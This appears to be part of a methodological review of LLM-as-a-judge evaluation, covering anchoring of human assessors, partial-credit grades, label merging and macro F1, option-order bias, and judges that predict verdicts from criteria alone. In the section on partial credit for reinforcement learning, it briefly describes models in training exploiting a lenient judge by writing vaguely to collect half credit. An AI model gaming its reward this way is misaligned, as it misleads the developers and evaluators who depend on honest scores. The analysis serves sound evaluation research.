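The run with the best citations had the worst nugget score of the 20 that assessors graded for content. A system can score this way by copying sentences from its sources and citing them, whether or not they answer the question. Kun-Third covered the most vital facts, but its citations often did not support its claims.

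### Did the label help or mislead?

The jump from 56% to 72% in 2024 has two obvious explanations. The first is that GPT-4o's label helped the assessors. An assessor who missed a sentence in the middle of a long passage might go back and find it after seeing "full support". The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In that case, the assessors would have chosen a different label, with equally good or better reason, if they hadn't seen GPT-4o's.

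The two conditions covered different topics, so the post-edited ones might also have been easier. The mix of labels explains little of the difference in agreement, though. If the assessors had agreed with each type of GPT-4o label as often as they did when labeling from scratch, the mix in the post-edited topics would have produced about 57% agreement. The topics could still have differed in other ways.

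The unchanged rate of large disagreements suggests that the assessors weren't approving labels without reading. The increase for partial support is harder to interpret, because a second opinion is most useful in borderline cases, but people also have the least reason to resist a wrong one there.

Agreement can't separate the two explanations. Suppose there are only two labels, and the model is right about 80 pairs and wrong about 20.

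| | Matches on the 80 right labels | Matches on the 20 wrong labels | Agreement with the model | Person correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60 | 5 | 65% | 75% |
| The label helps | 72 | 2 | 74% | 90% |
| The label anchors | 64 | 10 | 74% | 74% |

Agreement rises by nine points in both cases, but the grading improves a great deal in one and gets slightly worse in the other. To tell which has happened, researchers have to know where the model is wrong and look at those pairs separately.

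*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of ways evaluation with language models can go wrong, calls uncritical approval of a model's labels the rubber-stamp effect. It recommends comparing fully manual labels with model labels that people have verified, and treating the difference as a measure of bias. But that difference would also include any improvement that came from seeing the model's label. Its other suggestion, to insert deliberately wrong labels and see whether people catch them, is better. Some of these labels should be wrong by only one step, because the TREC assessors were apparently quite willing to reject a label that was two steps off, and a test with only blatant errors could miss the problem.

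A good experiment would also use the same pairs in every condition. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses this kind of design for labelling quotes. It compares the labels people gave to 200 quotes under four conditions. In the first, five people labelled each quote without suggestions. In the other three, people saw suggested tags as plain text, the same text with a note that it came from AI, or a coloured highlight on the suggested option.

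To test whether seeing the model's label first helps people judge citation support, researchers could randomly assign trained assessors to three groups. One would never see the model's label, one would see it first, and one would record their own label before seeing the model's. Several other people, working without the model, would decide the correct label for each pair of sentence and cited source. If seeing the label first helps, the second group should be more accurate than the first where the model is right, and no less accurate where it is wrong.

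### Experiments on advice from AI

*The LLM Effect* (2024) compared expert annotators' labels on transcripts with a language model's. Agreement averaged 43.9% when the experts worked without the model's suggestions and 71.5% when they had them. The paper concludes that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions clearly had a large influence, but higher agreement alone doesn't show that the experts' labels got worse. Labels made with a model's help are still a poor test of that model, because they make it look more accurate than independent labels would.

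In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate the defendant's probable guilt as high, medium or low. Each case had a known right answer. Participants also saw ratings from a fictitious AI system, which was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating.

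| | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct when the AI was wrong | 37% | 66% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases when the AI was right | 63% | 35% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong rating | 34% | 43% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 20% | 14% |

Here the AI's rating helped people about as much as it misled them. In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, the rating again misled people but had no significant benefit. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for those who hadn't.

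*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay arguing against having people correct a judge's labels, cites this work as evidence that the practice usually leads to blind agreement. The results don't support that, since only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment accepted the wrong rating. Many more, 46% of those who saw the rating first, changed it to "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. The equivalent in citation grading would be an assessor who sees a wrong "full support" and settles for "partial support". A study that counted only accepted labels would treat this as independent judgment.

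Judging first also gave only limited protection. People in that group were right 66% of the time before they saw the wrong rating, but 43% of the time once they had seen it and could confirm or change their judgment. That was not significantly better than the other group's 34%. So asking assessors for a label before showing them the model's isn't enough. Researchers have to keep that first label, and preferably give any disagreement to someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the person decides, the AI offers a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee examines the differences.

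These participants were laypeople judging short criminal cases. Trained assessors with a passage in front of them may be harder to sway, although doing the same job every day may make people more likely to defer. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it classed as high-risk reoffended.

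### Letting people choose the facts first

Anchoring can affect the nugget list as well as the labels. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that people decide what matters before they see any suggestion from a model, and that the model then only checks answers for those facts. Dietz has built a prototype that works like this:

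1. An expert reads the systems' answers in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights important text or types a note.
2. A model turns the highlight and note into a nugget in a standard form, which the expert can edit. The expert marks it as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. The model shows which answers match the nugget, with quotations and a grade for each. If the matches aren't what the expert intended, the expert can reword the nugget.
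4. After the model has matched all the nuggets, the expert looks at the ranking of systems, can isolate single nuggets to see their effect, and can change the weights.

In the paper's example, an expert highlights a statement that Mexico's avocado industry has attracted criminal groups and law-enforcement issues, and adds the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The model turns this into a question about how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and law-enforcement challenges in Mexico.

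This ought to reduce anchoring, because a person has to pick out each fact before the model does anything with it. It also makes a model less likely to set the criteria for judging text that a similar model wrote. But Dietz describes a prototype, reports no user study, and does not measure how long the work takes, whether experts choose different facts than they would when editing a draft, or whether the resulting scores are more accurate.

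Some anchoring could also remain. The expert starts from the systems' answers, so a fact that every system missed may never make it onto the list. The model's wording can also influence the expert. In the avocado example, the note mentions only crime, but the model's question adds back law enforcement from the highlighted text. An expert who accepts that wording makes the nugget harder to satisfy, perhaps unintentionally.

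In the last step, Dietz wants experts to check that the ranking agrees with their informed view of the systems. This can expose a bad nugget, but an expert who keeps adjusting weights until the ranking looks right may end up with a score that only reflects their existing opinion.

Dietz also objects to having people grade whole answers on their own, because giving a long response a single mark is tiring and graders' standards drift. That objection is weaker for citations, where an assessor compares one sentence with one passage. But people working alone still make careless mistakes there, as in the Joe Jonas case, and avoiding anchoring doesn't prevent those mistakes.

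### An hour of editing

The best evidence against rubber-stamping is how long people spent editing GPT-4o's nugget drafts. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues recorded an hour of editing per topic, compared with two and a half hours for writing a list from scratch. Each draft had 30 nuggets, so editing averaged two minutes per nugget, far longer than it takes to click "approve".

The assessors also changed the lists a good deal, cutting or merging more than half of the nuggets in each draft and leaving 14.1 on average. Lists written from scratch were similar, with an average of 13.7 nuggets, of which 59% were vital, compared with 61% in the edited lists. But the edited nuggets stayed close to the model's in length, averaging 7.0 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 6.8 in GPT-4o's own lists for those topics and 8.5 in the manual lists. The assessors seem to have chosen quite freely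 among the model's nuggets while keeping much of its phrasing, though the evidence is weak because the manual lists covered other topics.

An assessor who spends an hour on the task is unlikely to be rubber-stamping, but could still be anchored by what is on the screen. They can consider all 30 nuggets shown there carefully and still not think of one that is missing.

The hour and a half saved per topic is a real advantage, and would come to about 450 hours across all 301 topics of 2024. *DoGMaTiQ* points out that assessors have to learn each new topic and read its documents before they can write anything, which makes manual lists hard to scale. As a quicker compromise, assessors could spend ten or fifteen minutes noting the facts they expect before opening the draft, and save those notes. If the notes regularly contain vital facts that neither the draft nor the edited list includes, the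 draft is narrowing what assessors look for.

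## Expert-written rubrics: two grades or three

People can also write the whole list without a model draft. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 101 requests to deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report. The 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request, took more than 2,800 hours of human work. That is about 28 hours per request, including the time to write the request itself, compared with two and a half hours for a manual nugget list at TREC.

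One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both approved, and a third made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, by which they mean people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks, not specialists in each subject.

Only some of the criteria are nuggets. Others assess whether a report synthesises its sources, is clearly organised, or includes something a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors. An LLM judge labels each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a partially satisfied criterion counts for half its weight.

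### Agreement with two grades and with three

Three commercial agents answered every request, which produced 303 reports. Nine annotators graded them, and so did GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get a version with two grades, Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The macro F1 ranges below cover the three judges:

| Agent | Score, three grades | Score, two grades | Macro F1 with annotators, three grades | Macro F1 with annotators, two grades |
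|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.73–0.76 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72 |

Agreement was almost 0.2 higher with two grades than with three, and the ranking of the agents was the same. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". Their results support both parts of this conclusion less strongly than they appear to.

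The paper mentions a gap of 12 to 17 points between the judges and the best human agreement, but it doesn't report how often two annotators gave a criterion the same label. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether 0.55 is poor for this material. The paper also notes that its two-grade figures beat GPT-4.1's 0.71 on HealthBench, but the comparison means little because the criteria and the mix of labels differ.

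### What merging does to macro F1

Suppose an annotator and a judge each label the same 100 nuggets:

| Annotator's label | Judge: support | Judge: partial | Judge: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 30 | 9 | 1 | 40 |
| Partial | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| None | 1 | 7 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 34 | 20 | 46 | 100 |

With three labels:

- F1 for support = 60 / (40 + 34) = 0.81
- F1 for partial = 8 / (10 + 20) = 0.27
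- F1 for none = 84 / (50 + 46) = 0.88
- Macro F1 = 0.65

Now count every "partial" as "none". The two graders then agree on 4 + 3 + 7 + 42 = 56 nuggets that don't get full support:

- F1 for support = 60 / 74 = 0.81, as before
- F1 for everything else = 112 / (60 + 66) = 0.89
- Macro F1 = 0.85

Merging "partial" with "none" raises macro F1 by 0.20, about as much as in ResearchRubrics, although neither grader has changed any judgments. Ten of the 24 disagreements were between those two labels, so they no longer count. The average also no longer includes the F1 of 0.27 for "partial", which had a third of the weight even though the annotator used that label for only a tenth of the nuggets.

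Merging labels never lowers raw agreement, and it can lower macro F1 only in unusual data, such as when the graders agreed more on the middle label than on the others.

The same thing happens with real labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is a study of how models respond when users disagree with them. A judge and an expert labelled the model's original claim in each of 320 responses as maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced, and their kappa was 0.52. Merging the first two labels into one and the last two into another raised it to 0.67. Two people using all four labels had reached only 0.54, so the fine distinctions were about as hard for people as for the judge.

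ResearchRubrics used the same kind of merger, so the F1 for "satisfied" is identical under both schemes. This makes it possible to estimate how well the graders agreed on the middle label:

- F1 for partial = 3 × macro F1 with three labels − 2 × macro F1 with two labels + (F1 of the merged label − F1 for none)

In the example, the term in brackets is only 0.01. If it is also small in ResearchRubrics, the F1 for "partially satisfied" was between 0.10 and 0.23, depending on the judge and the agent. So Sharma and colleagues are right that annotators and judges disagreed badly about partial satisfaction. But that doesn't show that graders would do better with only two labels, because the two-grade figures come from graders who had three labels.

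### Telling the agents apart

The unchanged order is weak evidence about discriminative power because only three agents were ranked. Perplexity trails by about 0.1 under either scheme, and the other two differ by only 0.013 with three grades and 0.018 with two.

Partial credit slightly narrows the gap between the first and last agents, from 0.128 with two grades to 0.111 with three. Because a partial success earns half credit, doubling the difference between an agent's two scores gives the net share of the available weight on which it was partially successful. That share is 12% for Gemini, 13% for OpenAI and 16% for Perplexity, so Perplexity gains most from half credit. Sharma and colleagues don't test whether a wider gap separates the agents more reliably. That depends on how much each agent's scores vary from one request to the next.

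They describe the two-grade version as measuring strict compliance. It is strict about things a report should do but lenient about errors, because it counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". If a criterion with a weight of −4 penalises a report for confusing two drugs, and the judge labels the criterion partially satisfied, the three-grade version deducts 2 and the two-grade version deducts nothing. A consistently strict version would count "partially satisfied" as "satisfied" whenever the weight is negative.

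Length may also affect the comparison. Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,800 words, against 6,300 for OpenAI's and 7,500 for Gemini's. The correlation between length and score was between 0.20 and 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's reports, so length accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in either agent's scores. The correlation was lower for Perplexity's. Sharma and colleagues think longer reports score better mostly because they satisfy more criteria. They acknowledge that the judges might also favour length itself, and that only an experiment that varies length but not content could separate the two effects.

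### DRBench Pro

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, also found better agreement with two grades than with three, and cite ResearchRubrics as showing the same trend. Claude Opus 4.8, rather than experts, wrote all 44,102 criteria for 144 research requests, basing each on a link between two Wikipedia articles. To test the judges, people made 3,695 judgments on 12 reports.

The last column of this table applies the formula above without the term in brackets:

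| Judge | Macro F1, three grades | Macro F1, two grades | Estimated F1 for partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 | 0.16 |

Huang and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as their judge and a two-grade scale. But they also merged the labels afterwards, so the rise from 0.806 to 0.893 includes the same arithmetic effect and adds little support for the claim about ambiguity.

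DeepSeek agrees with people better than Qwen does on two grades but clearly worse on three, so a group that chose its judge using one scheme could choose the wrong judge for the other. Gemini's agreement with people on three grades is higher here than any judge's agreement on two grades in ResearchRubrics. The same Gemini model reached only 0.56 or 0.57 on three grades in ResearchRubrics, so a middle grade can evidently work well with some criteria and some judges.

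The 0.893 comes from a comparison with independent human labels. Two annotators labelled each criterion without seeing each other's labels or any judge's, and a third person settled the disagreements. Huang and colleagues call the resulting reference labels "human-reviewed", but the annotators were not reviewing a model's verdicts, which might have anchored them.

Before the third person stepped in, the annotators had a kappa of 0.841 on the three labels. This is good evidence that a middle grade need not be ambiguous, although an overall kappa can hide poor agreement on one label. Using only two labels doesn't seem to have improved agreement much elsewhere. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups labelled criteria as satisfied or not, and a criterion with several required conditions counted as satisfied only if all of them were met. Their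 kappa was 0.808, but the two figures can't be ranked because the material was different.

The written rules may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. In DRBench Pro, a report gets partial credit only if it states at least one substantive part of the required fact; mentioning the general topic earns no credit. One criterion for a report on early dungeon games concerns versions of *Hack* on different computers and their use of graphical tiles. The report discusses tiles in a different game, *Beneath Apple Manor*, so it does not meet the criterion.

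ResearchRubrics tells the judge to choose the middle grade if elements are "incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects". Two careful graders can easily disagree about depth. Many of its criteria also concern qualities other than facts. Judges and annotators disagreed slightly more often per criterion about references and combining information. A list of nuggets alone might do better, but neither benchmark tests that directly.

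### Finer scales in other studies

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. They prompted the model separately for each set of labels, which gives better evidence than merging the judge's verdicts afterwards.

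Comparing the five-label and three-label versions still doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. The five labels are correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant and outside the domain, which are kinds of answer rather than steps on a scale. The three labels are correct, contradictory and incorrect, with no label for partially correct answers. However, the most common confusion with five labels was between correct and partially correct, in both directions.

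Deng and colleagues also had the model grade each answer ten times and kept only the answers on which a large enough majority of the runs agreed. At the strictest threshold, 85.6% of the answers remained with two labels but only 54% with five. Accuracy against human grades on the remaining answers was 81.1% with two labels and 64.1% with five.

More grades don't always mean worse agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10, with 0–100 in between. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers more than the number of grades, and it didn't include scales with two or three grades.

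Using two grades also doesn't remove half-met criteria, because graders must still decide whether each one counts as satisfied. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges and human experts labelled criteria as satisfied or not. When the experts found a criterion unmet, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but the judges were systematically stricter than the experts about accepting that a criterion was satisfied. The paper suggests that people and models treated partial fulfilment differently, which would mean that the label "satisfied" was still ambiguous.

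The position of the line between two grades also matters. *AuthTrace* (2026) grades answers from 0 to 3, and one annotator and the judge disagreed mainly about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was correct or incorrect. A two-grade scheme that separated the 1s from the 2s would still have required the decision they disagreed on most.

### A comparison that would settle it

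To find out whether the middle grade itself causes trouble, researchers could randomly assign graders to two labels or three, with the same reports and criteria and a written rule for half-met criteria in both groups. They would then merge the labels from the three-grade group and compare its agreement with that of the two-grade group:

- If both reach a macro F1 of 0.85, the higher agreement with two grades is only arithmetic.
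- If the graders who had two labels reach 0.90 and the merged labels reach 0.85, the middle option made people or judges less consistent about full satisfaction.
- If the merged labels do better, the middle option helped, perhaps by keeping doubtful cases out of "satisfied".

At least two people should grade under each scheme to provide a human baseline for the judge's agreement. Deng and colleagues already have half of what is needed, since their model graded under both two and five labels. They could merge the five-label verdicts into "correct" and "everything else" and check whether accuracy matches the 76% from the two-label prompt.

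Discriminative power has to be tested differently, and Huang and colleagues have the data to do it. Three experts gave each of 72 reports an overall mark from 1 to 10. The benchmark's overall scores, which give no credit for partial satisfaction, had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' marks within each request. Recalculating the scores with half credit would show whether the middle grade brings the ranking of reports closer to the experts' ranking or further from it.

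### The wording of the criteria

Sharma and colleagues also tested how much the wording of a criterion matters. Many of their criteria include a short list of examples in brackets, and they had a model remove these without changing the rest of the text. Agreement with the annotators was one to four points higher with the examples than without.

In another test, a model expanded each criterion to about 100 words by adding details, definitions and examples. Macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points. With two grades, for instance, it fell from 0.760 to 0.564 on Gemini's reports. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert work.

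The drop may have a narrower explanation, because the expansion prompt included instructions to add "any information that may be missing" and to cover more facts. For example, the original criterion might require a report to mention a drug's side effect, while the expanded version also requires it to state how common the side effect is. A report that only mentions the side effect would fully meet the first criterion but only partly meet the second. The annotators' labels apparently stayed the same, so the judge and the annotators were using different criteria. New human labels for the expanded criteria would show how much of the drop comes from this mismatch.

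Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite rubrics once without adding requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each of three datasets. The datasets and judges differed from those in ResearchRubrics, but the result fits the view that the added content lowered agreement there, and that it matters less whether a person or a model chose the words.

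Han and Kim also rewrote only the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, while their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Judges can all interpret a clearer criterion the same way and still not interpret it as people intended.

Examples don't help every judge. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) added three graded examples and some context to rubrics for student essays. For word choice on one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders (tau) rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

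### The case for a middle grade

The best reason to keep a middle grade is that partly stated facts are common, and two-grade scoring counts them as missing. Suppose answers A and B each fully state five of ten facts. Answer A partly states the other five, and answer B omits them. Both score 0.5 with two grades, but A scores 0.75 if partly stated facts get half credit. The difference matters to a developer, because the system that wrote A needs to be more precise, while the one that wrote B needs to find more information.

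This doesn't require putting partial credit into the headline score. Huang and colleagues keep the judge's three-way labels and convert them to two grades only when calculating scores. Other groups could do the same and publish both versions, along with the agreement on each label. Readers could then see how much of a score depends on the label that graders apply least consistently. At TREC in 2024, half credit brought GPT-4o's totals closer to the assessors' without making its individual labels any more reliable, so a good match between totals isn't enough to show that the labels are reliable.

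Another argument for partial credit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If all the answers score zero, the model learns nothing from them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that partial credit helps most early in training, when nearly every answer is flawed, because it ranks partly correct answers above bad ones. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion.

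Much of this benefit comes from having many criteria, whether or not there is a middle grade. With 26 equally weighted criteria, an answer can get 27 different scores with two grades and 53 with three. The middle grade matters most when the list is short or the facts are so hard that no answer states any of them in full.

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can reach a specific scientific conclusion from raw tissue data. Only 5.9% of 792 attempts passed the strict check of the final answer. The rubric gave a denser score, with 94.2% of the attempts that had a complete set of rubric scores earning some credit for intermediate steps. Rubric scores from four LLM judges correlated strongly with each other (0.93 on average) but weakly with passing (0.24). Diks and colleagues use the rubric to diagnose failures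 and keep the strict check as the benchmark score.

Random errors by the judge average out over many criteria, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* points out, but models in training are likely to exploit a consistent tendency. If a judge gives half credit for vague mentions, a model can learn to write vaguely. Suppose a 400-word answer has room for eight facts stated in full or 20 stated vaguely. Strict scoring gives the precise answer 8 points and the vague one 0, while half credit gives them 8 and 10. But the value of 0.5 is only a convention. If a vague fact earned 0.25, the vague answer would score 5, below the precise answer's 8, and a vague fact would still earn more than a missing one.

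## Experiments on order, wording, batching and answer length

If a model in training can exploit a judge's leniency toward vague mentions, it can exploit other weaknesses too. Researchers look for these weaknesses by changing something that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the order of the options in the prompt, while keeping the answer's facts the same. Any effect has to be distinguishable from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge graded the same criterion on the same answer three times, and any two of its verdicts matched about 95% of the time, so roughly one verdict in 20 can differ when nothing has changed.

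### The order of the options

A judge that picks a score from 1 to 5 is answering a multiple-choice question and may favour an option because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models for this bias on two sets of chatbot replies, one set of short stories and one of news summaries.

If the scores are always listed in the same order, a preference for the last position is indistinguishable from a preference for the score printed there. Xu and colleagues therefore had each judge grade every text ten times, with the scores in a different order each time. Five of the orders are rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1), and the other five are rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score appears twice in every position, so a judge that scores only on the text will pick each position 20% of the time, regardless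 of the texts' quality.

Most of the judges picked some positions more often than others. On the news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no preference for any position.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the four answers to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten orders and once by average score over ten readings of the usual order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

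Ties may account for some of the changes in the top answer. A judge that reads the same list ten times with no randomness gives nearly the same whole number each time, so two of the four answers can share first place. Averaging over different orders gives finer scores. If two answers both get 4.0 in the usual order but average 4.1 and 3.9 over the rotated orders, the top answer may count as changed even though the two were tied in the usual order. Xu and colleagues do not say how they broke ties. GPT-OSS 120B, the judge with almost no position preference, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to unstable scores for individual texts, but ties would also produce it.

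The remedy is to average over several orders. The full version takes ten times as many judge calls, but three orders gave 70% of its improvement in correlation with human ratings and five gave 87%. Ten readings of a single order gave only 8%. Random shuffles worked about as well as the balanced set. The improvement was modest, at most 0.08 in correlation, and was statistically significant for eight of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

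Nugget assignment has only three labels, so three readings are enough to put each label in each position once:

| Reading | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | Partial support | No support |
| 2 | Partial support | No support | Support |
| 3 | No support | Support | Partial support |

The final label could be the majority choice, or the score could be the average of the three values. Either option triples the computation needed for grading. Xu and colleagues found that fixes requiring less computation were less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and showing it two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

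They also varied the number of options, and five of the six judges had a stronger position preference with two options than with three. The sixth was equally biased with both. This slightly supports using a middle grade, although these scales rated overall quality, and a yes-or-no question about a single fact may leave less room for position preference.

The order of the criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as a story's coherence and its surprise, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80 points.

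AutoNuggetizer also labels several nuggets per prompt, after sorting them by importance. If they stay in that order for labelling, vital nuggets will tend to come before okay ones, and a judge that gives credit more readily near the top of a list will inflate the scores for the nuggets that count most. Shuffling the nuggets before labelling would avoid this bias without extra model calls.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

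Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the text of a criterion predicts the verdict. They had Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, judge answers from four other models against the HealthBench criteria. They then trained a simple classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion, without the question or the answer.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. The classifier also beat guessing on the criteria from ResearchRubrics. Bagaria and colleagues take these results as a reason to doubt that judges base their verdicts on the answers.

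However, a judge that read every answer and made no mistakes would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the criteria require something that 90% of answers contain, such as advice to see a doctor, and the other half require something that only 10% contain, such as a dose adjusted for kidney function. A classifier that has learned only which criteria are harder to meet can predict "met" for the first half and "unmet" for the second, and it will be right 90% of the time without seeing an answer. In the HealthBench data, the criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average, which fits this explanation, since a longer criterion usually requires more.

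The harmful possibility is that the judge does what the classifier does and decides from the criterion. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the criterion and change the answer. Bagaria and colleagues had another small model, Mistral 7B, write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The last column below shows what a judge that flipped a coin would produce:

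| Judge's verdicts on the two answers | Share of pairs | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% | 25% |
| Same verdict for both | 44.4% | 50% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 25% |

If Mistral wrote the answers as instructed, the judge was right on about 60% of them (37.7 plus half of 44.4). That is very poor, but not quite what a judge that ignored the answers would do, which is to give both answers in a pair the same verdict nearly every time. Both verdicts were wrong in 17.8% of pairs, which suggests that the judge was confused or that Mistral didn't write the answers as instructed, though Bagaria and colleagues did inspect the pairs by hand.

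In a second test, the answer stayed the same and the criterion was reversed. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. This is weaker evidence, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin meets neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin". The judge marked both versions as unmet in 82.4% of cases for the first model's answers.

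The results may also reflect the judge more than the rubrics. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced RuVerBench, a set of criteria with human labels for research reports and for records of AI agents writing software. On the research reports, Llama 3.1 8B, another small model from 2024, had a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, barely better than guessing. The newer Qwen3.5 9B, about the same size, reached 88.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%. A judge can't score that high from the criteria alone unless they nearly determine the labels.

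Anyone who runs a nugget judge can check it the same way, by deleting the one sentence that states a nugget and grading the answer again. The label should drop to no support. If it doesn't, the judge is relying on the nugget's wording, its own knowledge or a looser match elsewhere in the answer.

### Strict and flexible instructions

The wording of the general instructions can matter as much as the wording of a criterion. RuVerBench compared a standard prompt with a strict one, which told the judge to accept only explicit and complete coverage, and a flexible one, which told it to accept the same meaning in other words. Six models graded a fifth of the benchmark with each prompt. The table shows the range of changes in balanced accuracy, in percentage points:

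| Material | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | −2.5 to +2.4 | −4.0 to +1.0 |
| Coding records | −8.1 to +1.8 | −9.2 to +11.8 |

Neither prompt was reliably better. On the coding records, the strict prompt helped the two weakest judges most, by 8.5 and 11.8 points, and hurt Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, by 9.2.

These large swings may come from very few verdicts. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were unmet, so a fifth of the criteria would include about 29 unmet ones. Balanced accuracy gives those 29 half the weight, so changing one of their verdicts moves the overall figure by nearly two points, and changing six can move it by ten. Wording made little difference on the research reports, which have a more even mix of labels and are closer to the answers that nugget judges grade. Sharma and colleagues saw much larger drops when they expanded the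 criteria themselves, but this changed what the criteria required.

### One criterion or the whole list

A judge can grade each criterion in a separate call or grade the whole list at once. Separate calls use more tokens because the judge rereads the answer each time. Verdicts given together may influence one another.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) both ways on nine human-graded datasets. RiceChem, a set of students' chemistry answers, is the closest to nugget scoring, because its criteria are about whether an answer contains particular points. HealthBench's criteria are also yes-or-no. For ELLIPSE, people graded English learners' essays on several levels for qualities such as grammar.

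Accuracy differed significantly between separate and joint grading in only two of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets), both on ELLIPSE. Even when grading separately, the judges matched the human grade on just 14% to 30% of the ELLIPSE criteria, so those two differences are weak evidence about checking facts. With separate grading, accuracy was 76% to 79% on RiceChem and 70% to 80% on HealthBench, and joint grading did not change it significantly on either dataset.

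Giving the judge the whole rubric at once cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini and by 18% for DeepSeek. The saving is smaller than the number of calls would suggest, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. The comparison is limited because the joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, under model names that don't identify a fixed version, and because some datasets are too small to reliably show a difference of a few points.

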